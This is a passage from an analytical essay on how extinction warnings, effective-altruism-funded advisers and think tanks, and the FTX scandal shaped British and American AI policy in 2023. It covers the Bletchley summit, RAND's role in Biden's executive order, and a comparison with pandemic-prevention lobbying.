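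When the statement came out, Sunak shared it on Twitter and told broadcasters that the government was "looking very carefully" at the risk. He cited the previous week's meeting as evidence that he was already acting. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, pointed out that the government still preferred not to put rules for the industry into law. The statement did not change that preference that year.

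Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before meeting President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the warning that "dozens of leading experts" had issued the week before and the meeting with the company heads. Hassabis and Amodei supplied quotations welcoming the summit. Sunak also said that day that he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" the prime minister into action.

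On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". In the same speech, *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he announced the three laboratories' promise of access to their models. He was more guarded when asked whether he himself believed in an existential risk. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reports that he talked first about jobs and misuse, then about systems with abilities their creators had not foreseen, and attributed the talk of existential danger to other people.

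Sunak still relied on the same argument in the autumn. At the Royal Society in October, he admitted that some experts thought the danger would never arise. But he said that when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of it, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". A newspaper article under his name four days later carried the headline *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it* (2023). Both the speech and the article based the case for action on who was worried, without requiring him to decide whether they were right.

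Sunak had other reasons for wanting a summit on extreme risks. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak chose the subject to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies. Observers also thought that Britain wanted influence after Brexit and that Sunak, who was unpopular, wanted a cause before an election. These motives explain why he wanted to lead on some part of AI policy. The warnings from scientists and company heads made extinction a respectable part to choose. It had not been respectable when Jean-Pierre laughed at the question in Washington.

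The evidence that the extinction statement influenced policy is much weaker for the United States. Biden's staff did not mention the statement when they explained the executive order, whereas the British prime minister quoted it in full, so it probably influenced Biden less.

### How independent the messengers were

It is tempting to call Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei "non-EA messengers", but the label fits some of them much better than others.

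Hinton is the clearest example of a scientist whose authority did not depend on effective altruism. He had been famous among computer scientists for decades before the movement existed, and it had neither funded nor inspired the work that earned him his reputation. Bengio is nearly as clear an example. His institute in Montreal accepted a grant for AI safety research from Open Philanthropy in 2017, but by then he was already one of the most influential researchers in the field.

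Altman is a harder case because he shared many of the movement's beliefs about AI, and Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in an arrangement that gave the funder a seat on the company's board. But ministers wanted to meet him in 2023 because he ran the company that had made ChatGPT. The movement's money had been useful to OpenAI when it was a small nonprofit, but by 2023 that money was insignificant beside Microsoft's investment.

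FTX and Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of effective altruism, had both invested in Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, and some of its researchers shared the movement's view of AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak nevertheless received Amodei in Downing Street about six months after FTX collapsed, and the British government quoted Amodei in its announcement of the AI Safety Summit.

The British government's welcome of Amodei is a problem for part of this explanation. If AI safety had needed untainted messengers to protect it from the scandal, the government should have been wary of Amodei, whose company had taken more money from FTX than any other messenger's, but it showed no sign of this. His position as the head of a leading laboratory seems to have outweighed the connection, or nobody in Downing Street thought the connection mattered.

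The statement also had roots in the movement, because its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, had received some of its funding from FTX. The Center used its staff and contacts to collect the signatures, and the signatories gave the statement its authority. Campaigns commonly divide the work this way. A medical charity that wants a ban on smoking in cars will usually ask doctors to sign its letter, and the doctors' opinion is no less sincere because a charity collected their signatures.

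Effective altruists had helped pay for the research and the organisation behind the warning, and people with other sources of authority made it credible to governments. "Non-EA" therefore describes how the warning looked to most of its audience better than it describes its origins.

### The companies' interest in the warning

Critics suggested that company heads were warning about their own products out of self-interest. Altman had told the Senate that he supported licences for the most powerful models. A large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires more easily than a new competitor can, so a rule written with its help may protect it from competition. The warning also advertises the product, because it implies that the technology is powerful enough to end civilization one day. And a government worried about future superintelligence may pay less attention to what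 companies are doing now with people's data, jobs and creative work.

Researchers and civil society leaders made the last of these complaints most often. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that AI was "already causing problems in the present" and needed democratic regulation. Many of Schaake's allies thought Sunak was using talk of distant dangers to court technology companies while leaving them unregulated. Their suspicion was understandable, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both just opened offices in London, and Sunak presented himself as the industry's friend in the same speeches in which he warned about its technology.

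Corporate strategy can explain why Altman signed the warning, but it does little to explain why hundreds of academics did. Hinton and Bengio are the strongest counterexamples. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak, and Bengio was a university professor with no company to protect.

Meta's absence from the signatories is weak evidence against the theory that company heads signed out of self-interest. Signing could have been good business for its rivals but not for Meta, which was making its model weights available to outside researchers and had more to lose from licences. Its absence fits LeCun's sincere disbelief in the danger equally well.

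Altman's record is better evidence, because he stated this belief years before he testified to the Senate in 2023. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to advertise then and no rival laboratories to exclude, though he could still have found the belief convenient by 2023.

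Experiments by Fabrizio Gilardi, Emma Hoes and colleagues at the University of Zurich suggest that extinction warnings do not distract the public from AI's present harms. Huber, writing for the university, reports that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to those harms. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. But governments can deal with only a limited number of issues at once, and the early plans for Bletchley did neglect present harms. Vice President Harris's office had to help get civil society leaders invited, according to a person familiar with the matter.

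The companies did not get everything critics accused them of wanting. No government introduced licences in 2023, and the voluntary arrangements that governments settled for suited the firms well enough but did not keep out competitors. The companies' influence is clearer in what governments left out. In the Cabinet Room, Sunak heard about the danger from people who intended to keep building the technology, and he came away wanting tests and a summit. Scientists who wanted a pause did not get a comparable meeting.

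### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Governments had heard similar warnings from famous people almost a decade earlier. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, published an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. Hawking, Russell, Musk, Norvig and Hassabis all signed it.

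These warnings got plenty of press coverage, but no government set up an institute or made a rule in response. FTX did not exist yet, and effective altruism was small and well regarded, so a bad reputation cannot explain the failure. A shortage of eminent messengers cannot explain it either. Hawking was probably the best-known scientist alive, Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, and three of the five 2015 signatories named above later signed the extinction statement.

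One difference is that the 2015 letter gave ministers nothing to do, even if they agreed with all of it. It called for more research, and Musk gave $10 million to pay for some. The extinction statement did not ask for a specific policy either, but it described the danger as a global priority on the level of nuclear war, which is plainly a matter for governments.

The attitude of other AI researchers was a bigger obstacle. Hawking was a physicist, so specialists could tell a journalist or an official that he did not understand AI. Andrew Ng, then head of AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If Krueger is right that researchers who disagreed with Ng feared for their careers, an official who consulted experts in 2015 would have heard mostly from the sceptics. By 2023 two of the three scientists who had shared the Turing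 Award for neural networks were warning about the risk, and officials would have found the experts divided.

The change in the technology probably mattered most. In 2015 the most advanced AI systems could label photographs and play old video games. Nobody could show a president or prime minister a system that made the warning feel urgent, and no minister had to make decisions about AI that year. Altman believed much the same thing in 2015 as in 2023, but in 2015 he ran a programme for start-ups, and governments had no reason to ask him about extinction. Once ChatGPT had made him famous, he could raise the subject in both the Senate and Downing Street in the space of nine days.

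## Advisers and funders already in place in Washington and London

In 2015 hardly anyone in government had the job of thinking about dangerous AI, so an official worried by Hawking's warning had few colleagues to ask. By 2023 people who took the danger seriously worked in the White House, in congressional offices and at the think tanks that officials consult. The foundation Open Philanthropy had paid for much of this. Perhaps AI safety made its gains because these people were already in place when officials wanted advice about ChatGPT, and because they stayed in place after the FTX scandal.

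They may also explain something that ChatGPT does not, which is where Biden's staff found a reporting rule based on computing power.

### How a policy network works

A policy network is a group of advisers, officials, researchers and funders who know each other through jobs and grants, and who supply governments with people and proposals. Its members do not need to share an employer or agree on a plan. A member may be a White House official one year and a think-tank researcher the next, and may sincerely believe that nobody is directing them.

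Networks of this kind influence governments in several ways:

- Funders pay for staff. In the United States, a 1970 law called the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits cover the salaries of specialists who work in Congress or federal agencies, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023.
- Researchers supply drafts, which save time for an official who has to write a rule within weeks.
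- Members recommend each other for posts, since a new official who needs specialists often starts with former colleagues.
- Experts testify, which puts a proposal on the public record and in front of legislators who might adopt it.

The influence of these advisers and funders does not depend on public support. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff contrast the "elite-led project" of reducing extreme AI risks with mass movements such as those on climate change and animal welfare. They attribute the project's rise partly to its closeness to major donors and to its members' work in leading laboratories and policy debates. An elite-led project mainly needs to keep the confidence of a few hundred people, whereas a mass movement loses power when the public turns against it.

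### Open Philanthropy's grants in Washington

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank and an ally of effective altruists, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from the end of 2023, that groups like Open Philanthropy had started building a policy network almost ten years earlier. The largest grants went to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Most of the sums below come from Politico. The October 2023 RAND grant comes from *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), a page published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The Rethink Priorities grant comes from Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

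| Recipient | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its launch in 2019 | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
| First Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million |
| Rethink Priorities, for work on AI governance | 2022 | $2.7 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million |
| RAND, for emerging technology, including AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND, for biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |
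| RAND, for several initiatives | October 2023 | $10.5 million |

CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had previously run the US intelligence community's advanced research agency. Matheny held senior technology posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND. While in the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher who later became Biden's special adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites documents showing that Matheny used the 1970 law to bring him in. Georgetown went on paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Open Philanthropy had contributed only by funding CSET, where both men had worked.

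The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in government for a year or more. Politico says Open Philanthropy "effectively created" it in 2022. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation before they could set up their own organisation. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were working in government. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had chosen three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and for the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce.

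RAND was a different kind of recipient, because it was already one of the best-known research organisations in Washington and had worked for the government since the 1940s. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* reports that it had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue. The $15.5 million it received in the spring of 2023 was less than 5% of that, but Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend it. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records that he put the April gift into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. This gave AI policy far more weight at RAND than 5% of revenue would suggest.

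Open Philanthropy also funded another think tank, the Center for a New American Security. One of its grants, in 2020, supported the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Rethink Priorities used its own grant to finance a new institute on frontier AI, which began publishing in September 2023.

### From a licensing memo to a reporting rule

One proposal can be traced most of the way from this network to Biden's executive order. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist, had worked with Matheny in the White House before both moved to RAND in 2022. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the creator of eBay. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, said it was "not a RAND report",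 and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott had wanted discretion because the plan was unfinished.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in the same month. Alstott had probably been working on the plan for some time if he had already shared it with about 40 staff by 19 April, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. The foundation says it gave the money because it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work on technology and security. It seems to have chosen people who already held these views and given them staff and time.

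Matheny presented a milder proposal to the House science committee on 22 June. In his written testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked the government to make companies report large computing clusters, large models, and training runs above 10^26 operations. He also asked for risk assessments before training and red-team tests before release. According to Politico, he recommended licensing to the committee too, although it is not on his written list.

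Others made similar proposals that summer. In July a Carnegie Endowment article (2023) called for a simple register of who was training the most advanced generative models, arguing that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them. In August Matheny argued in the Washington Post for regulating the AI supply chain, pointing out that someone had leaked a Meta model online and the company could not get it back (GlobeSt, *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI*, 2023). Early in September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan to let only licensed companies work on models like GPT-4 (WIRED, *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License*, 2023).

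Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. His statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), made six proposals. The most ambitious was an independent assessment of frontier models during training and before release, based on the government's reviews of rocket launches. It would have let officials hold back a model until its developer had fixed any serious problems, which is close to a licensing requirement.

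Six weeks later Biden signed the order. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) covers much of the same ground:

| Subject | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | Executive order, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Report those above 1,000 AI chips | Report those above 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check customers | Report those above 10^20 operations per second |
| Models above 10^26 operations | Report training runs | Follow security procedures during and after training | Report training and security measures |
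| Testing | Assess risks before training, test before release | Independent assessment, with unsafe models held back | Report test results |
| Customers of cloud companies | Check all who train large models, through federal contracts | Check all who run very large computations | Report foreign customers who train large models |
| Sharing safety problems | No proposal | Legal protection for companies that share them | No such protection in the reporting rules |
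| Synthetic DNA | No proposal | Compulsory checks on customers and sequences | Voluntary screening, which federal research funders would require of their suppliers |

The order was weaker than Alstott's testimony on almost every subject. It covered most of his subjects, but it turned several of his requirements into duties to inform the government and left out the power to stop a dangerous model. Even the cluster rule was looser. An advanced AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the order's limit. However, Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a letter to RAND the following year, as part of an inquiry, that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

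Biden's order most closely matches Matheny's June testimony, which already combined the reporting rule with the figure of 10^26. The figure alone is weak evidence, because Alstott described it as several times larger than any previous system, and anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models while sparing existing ones might have picked the same power of ten. The whole combination is harder to attribute to coincidence. Just over four months after Matheny's testimony, Biden had ordered reports on training runs and clusters, checks on cloud customers, and the DNA screening that Alstott wanted.

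### RAND's part in the order

RAND accepts that it contributed to the order but disputes how much. Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had shaped parts of it. According to Cruz's letter, which summarises the report, Alstott and others gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Another Politico article, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, says the order drew on extensive input from senior RAND staff.

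RAND's spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 the organisation told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. Both statements can be true if Alstott and his colleagues did the work. Cruz was hostile to RAND and also accused it of helping the government to censor Americans, so his letter is more reliable as a record of what Politico reported than as an interpretation of it.

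Whether RAND drafted the text or only recommended what it should require, it probably had a real influence on the one binding duty that the order placed on developers. An official who accepts a recommendation to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations has accepted most of the rule, whoever writes the final wording.

Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technology, complained of Politico's "conspiratorial tone" in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. He said that RAND had advised policymakers for decades: "It is literally what we do." His centre, he said, had not been directly involved in the order and had not known about it. He added that the companies had already promised to protect their model weights in July, months before his team published its report. This timing rules out his report as the source of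 the idea, but not RAND as a whole, because Matheny had asked in June for security requirements to prevent the theft of large models.

Some of Nevo's colleagues at RAND, however, worried that the organisation had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy. They said so at a meeting, and Bordelon obtained a recording. He told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that he did not think it unusual for officials to move to a think tank and keep advising the government. He thought the bigger issue was their ties to a movement close to the leading AI companies.

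The original plan for licences failed. Biden could use an existing law to order companies to report, but a licensing system would almost certainly have needed a new law, which Congress did not pass. The network's allies also disagreed about licensing. Altman supported it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that it looked like "picking winners". An order that President Trump issued in 2026 shares some tasks with Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it forbids federal agencies to impose licensing on AI products (Defense One, 2026).

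### The people of the British taskforce

The London advisers worked for a public body, so their names were easier to find. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, led the design of the taskforce and then the preparations and negotiations for the Bletchley summit, according to his own website. He was on leave from Entrepreneur First, a company he had co-founded to back start-ups. Ian Hogarth, also an investor, chaired the taskforce, and Clifford was vice-chair of its advisory board.

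The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, investigated the taskforce in October 2023 and alleged widespread conflicts of interest. It objected to Clifford because two co-founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First, and the taskforce would test models from Hassabis's laboratory, among others. This complaint was unrelated to effective altruism. The Citizens also questioned Yoshua Bengio's presence because his institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google since 2016.

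It identified two members as effective altruists. Paul Christiano had publicly supported the movement. He had led a research team at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, which the government was also using as a technical partner. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, he was working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky.

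David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher who says he initiated the extinction statement, was one of only two "expert researchers" on the taskforce's list. The Citizens counted about $2.3 million in grants to him from Open Philanthropy and similar funders, and noted that he had mentored people for 80,000 Hours. The grants are weaker evidence of his beliefs than Christiano's own writing is of Christiano's. Many academics who wanted to study AI safety before 2023 had few other funders to apply to.

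The Citizens argued that the summit focused on distant catastrophes because of the combined influence of big technology companies and effective altruism. The dates make this doubtful for the researchers it named. By early June, Sunak had decided to hold a summit, but the taskforce did not announce its advisory board until September. The board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who was unlikely to be there to represent effective altruism. Christiano and Krueger could have influenced which dangers the taskforce tested for, but they joined after ministers had chosen the summit's subject. Clifford was involved earlier, but The Citizens did not accuse him of belonging to the movement.

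In October, Politico made the stronger claim that researchers with ties to effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The names published by The Citizens do not support that. They fit a simpler account in which the government needed people who could examine frontier models, found few outside the companies, and hired from a small field that effective altruists had helped to fund. Nevo similarly said that the movement had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI security, so anyone with long experience in the subject had probably come across it.

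The Citizens also found that Christiano was a director of Ought, a nonprofit that had received $5 million from FTX's fund in 2022. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an article based on the investigation, quoted a commentator who thought that anyone who had taken such money should return it. Byline Times also asked the department responsible for the taskforce about its rules on conflicts of interest, but got no reply. This attempt to use the scandal against a government adviser came while Bankman-Fried was on trial, and it had no visible effect.

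### Why the scandal left the network standing

FTX had not paid for most of this work. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook and his software company, Asana, so his foundation kept making grants after FTX collapsed. CSET alone had received $97 million by the end of 2021, before FTX's Future Fund opened. That was more than three times what the fund later set aside for AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, at about the time the center lost FTX as a donor.

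The members also had their own credentials. Before joining RAND, Matheny had been an assistant director of national intelligence and a member of the National Security Commission on AI. Alstott had managed research programmes for the intelligence agencies, including work on AI and biosecurity. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who had helped to design the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. An official in 2023 could treat any of them as a former colleague with relevant experience, without thinking about effective altruism. They would have lost their influence only through their own misconduct, and nobody suggested that they had taken part in Bankman-Fried's fraud.

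Few people outside the field had noticed the network before October 2023. Politico's report appeared 17 days before Biden signed the order. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) presented the fellowships to Fortune's readers as a revelation. VentureBeat's reporter had spent much of the year trying to understand effective altruism's influence on AI, yet wrote about RAND's report on model weights without realising that all five of its authors had strong connections to the movement. The reporter learned this from Politico's story the next day.

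Most of the information was public. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, and Open Philanthropy published its grants. Alstott's request for secrecy was an exception. The network stayed out of the news mainly because AI policy had been too obscure for reporters to investigate. Once the subject drew the attention that gave the advisers their chance, journalists had a reason to ask who paid them.

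The money may have discouraged criticism too. Bordelon told Schreckinger that it was hard to get policy experts who doubted the focus on extinction to say so publicly, because Open Philanthropy funded so many of their organisations. For this reason, several researchers in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* asked Politico not to name them. One of them called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". Nobody can check these anonymous complaints, but a fear of losing grants is plausible in a field with one dominant funder.

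Critics focused mostly on the power these advisers and funders held at the time, rather than on FTX. Politico's October article mentions Bankman-Fried only to explain what effective altruism is. Its main complaints are that the fellowships create conflicts of interest and that the fellows draw attention away from bias, privacy and copyright. Critics could build a case without relying on the scandal because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy sat on the company's board, and Matheny was one of five trustees with power over its future directors.

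### How much the network explains

Horizon and Open Philanthropy deny that they steered policy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that it did not select applicants for their beliefs about AI, and that it did not send fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Both noted that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

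A document from August 2022 somewhat weakens the denial. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. An organisation that describes what it cares about can attract mostly people who agree with it, even if it doesn't test anyone's beliefs. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, thought that fellows, whatever their beliefs, should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

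Even so, working in an office does not prove influence over it. Young's office said that its Horizon fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Senior aides supervised Heinrich's fellow. Senators have an obvious reason to play down the influence of outsiders, but the results in Congress support their accounts. More Horizon fellows worked in Congress than anywhere else in the government, yet it passed only one AI bill in 2023. The executive order came from the White House, where the important connections were former officials, not the fellows.

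The network did not convert many legislators either. Ted Lieu, an influential congressman on AI, listened to an advocate for limits on open-source models but would not commit himself. He told Politico that he was unsure whether AI posed such extreme threats, and wondered why the same groups rarely asked him to regulate facial recognition. Schumer had heard experts disagree about the danger and promised only to "look at it seriously". The network was better at getting witnesses before Congress. RAND and CSET provided two of the three witnesses at the Senate hearing where Alstott spoke, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), and two of the five at the hearing where Matheny spoke, according to the House Science Committee.

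Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who studies harms to marginalised groups, complained that effective altruists were better funded and "much more coordinated" than civil rights organisations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the effective altruists' methods with those of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had built a similar network. Open Philanthropy's spending was not extraordinary by the standards of corporate lobbying. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. But those companies lobbied on many issues, including taxes and antitrust, while Open Philanthropy was paying for specialists on a subject that few others would fund.

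The network explains the content of the gains better than their timing. CSET opened in 2019, and Matheny and Buchanan reached the White House in 2021, but no government required reports on large training runs until after ChatGPT's release. The advisers had apparently been unable to make Biden want such a rule, but because they had spent years on the subject, they could supply a workable one once he did.

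National-security officials would also have acted on some of these dangers without encouragement from effective altruists. Biden's requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers extended a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The restrictions on selling chips to China, which officials announced a month before FTX collapsed, were meant to keep America ahead of a rival. A government worried about hackers, biological weapons and China would probably have wanted to know who was training the most powerful models.

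It is hard to tell how much credit belongs to effective altruism, because Matheny and Alstott were both effective altruists and national-security officials. They could accurately describe the reporting rule as a precaution against stolen models and pandemics caused by homemade pathogens. Their colleagues in government could agree without accepting any claims about extinction or knowing anything about the movement.

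## Comparison cases that separate the explanations

In 2023, AI safety had public attention, famous messengers and an established network, so each of these is consistent with its policy gains that year. It had also just been through the FTX scandal. To separate the effects of these four factors, we need cases in which at least one was missing.

### Why before and after cannot settle the matter

FTX filed for bankruptcy 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Every gain of 2023 came after both events, so comparing 2022 with 2023 measures only their combined effect.

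Nobody can observe how much influence AI safety would have had in 2023 if FTX had survived, so nobody can directly measure how much the scandal hurt it.

Invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose that influence on governments runs from 0 to 10, and that AI safety rose from 1 in late 2022 to 8 in late 2023. At least three stories fit that rise:

| Invented scenario | Influence in 2022 | 2023 without the scandal | 2023 as it happened | Effect of the scandal |
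|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scandal was harmless | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The scandal did harm, but ChatGPT outweighed it | 1 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| The scandal helped slightly | 1 | 7 | 8 | +1 |

In the second scenario, ChatGPT added 9 points and the scandal took away 2, but an observer would see only the net rise of 7. The third scenario is possible because the scandal may have pushed advocates to let scientists speak for them and to mention effective altruism less.

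To estimate how much the FTX scandal hurt AI safety, we can look at a cause that suffered the same scandal but didn't benefit from ChatGPT. If that cause lost influence, AI safety may have lost about as much from the scandal. This works only if the scandal hurt both causes equally and nothing else affected the other cause's influence.

It also depends on the assumption that a scandal removes a fixed amount of influence. A scandal might instead remove a share of the influence a group would otherwise have had, so the groups with the most to gain would lose the most. If the share were a fifth, a group heading for 10 points of influence would lose 2, while a group stuck at 1 would lose only 0.2, too little for anyone to notice.

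### AI safety before ChatGPT

The years before 2022 are the easiest comparison, because AI safety had some of its later advantages and no scandal. Hawking and Russell warned the public in 2014, but no government acted. By 2021, people from the network that Open Philanthropy had funded held White House posts, and they also failed to get a rule on frontier models. So neither famous scientists nor well-placed advisers were enough by themselves to change policy.

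These years don't show what the two could have achieved together. When Matheny and Buchanan were in the White House in 2021, Hinton was still at Google and had not begun his public warnings. Officials might have been ready to help if he had resigned that year, even without a chatbot, but Hinton has said that the abilities of the new language models changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. The technology that caught the public's attention also led one of the most important messengers to speak out, so the two explanations overlap.

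The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China before ChatGPT came out, which counts against the view that strong measures on AI needed public attention. The restrictions were binding and hurt large companies, but rivalry with China gave officials a reason to act that did not depend on voters or newspapers. The same rivalry could conceivably have led to a reporting rule for large models eventually, though the administration had shown no sign of one by the time FTX fell.

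### Pandemic prevention after FTX

Pandemic prevention is the closest comparison for how AI safety would have fared without ChatGPT. Effective altruists ranked pandemics beside AI among the dangers to humanity, and both Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried funded work to prevent them. Pandemic prevention was also much more closely tied to Bankman-Fried than AI safety was. He and his younger brother Gabe founded Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Congress and supported candidates.

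The group's biggest request failed before the scandal. It lobbied for $30 billion in federal money for pandemic prevention, according to 80,000 Hours' *Let's get serious about preventing the next pandemic*, but did not get it. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists H.R. 5376 among the group's targets. That bill began as President Biden's Build Back Better plan and became the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, without the pandemic money. Probably few voters were asking for the money, which made it easy to cut. Money and lobbyists could not guarantee a large gain, even when Bankman-Fried was rich and admired and the country had just lived through a pandemic.

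A smaller request succeeded after the collapse. Guarding Against Pandemics had also lobbied on the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. Biden signed it on 29 December 2022, less than seven weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Nobody seems to have held the Bankman-Frieds' support against the Act. Max Moran even suggested in The American Prospect's *Ashish Jha and the Moral Horror of Too Little Progress* (2023) that the new office could be seen as Bankman-Fried's effort "bearing fruit".

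That probably gives him too much credit. A Senate committee had approved a version of the act in March 2022 and said it combined ideas from 41 bills and 35 senators, according to Sekar (2023), in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*. The act also cost little, with no major new funding for preparedness, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). Still, the case shows that a proposal with many sponsors could survive the disgrace of one of its supporters, even while his arrest was in the news.

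Guarding Against Pandemics largely stopped functioning. It ended its contracts to lobby Congress, and its campaign committee raised nothing after 26 October 2022, according to *The Last Trace of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Political Ambitions* (2024), a Politico Magazine article. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Guarding Against Pandemics* show revenue of $23.7 million in 2022 and only $25 in 2023. FTX's new managers alleged that the group had bought its $3.3 million Washington townhouse with customers' money. The group took the house off the market and said Gabe Bankman-Fried had left, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Property Linked to FTX Customer Funds Pulled From Market*.

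The clearest political setback was in California. The Bankman-Fried brothers had recruited Max Henderson, a former Google executive, to promote a ballot measure that would raise income tax by 0.75 percentage points on earnings above $5 million for ten years. Half the money would have gone to a new state institute for detecting and preventing pandemics. Official analysts expected the tax to raise $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What’s the fate of California’s pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). The campaign collected more than $21 million, about $12 million of it from Alameda and $10 million from Open Philanthropy's political arm.

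By late 2023 the campaign had $78.56 left. Politicians who had endorsed the measure stopped talking about it once Bankman-Fried was disgraced, and Henderson struggled to find donors. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that an opponent would attack the measure by asking, "Why does Sam Bankman-Fried get to write the law?" The proponents withdrew it in June 2024, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Provide Funding for Pandemic Detection and Prevention* (2024).

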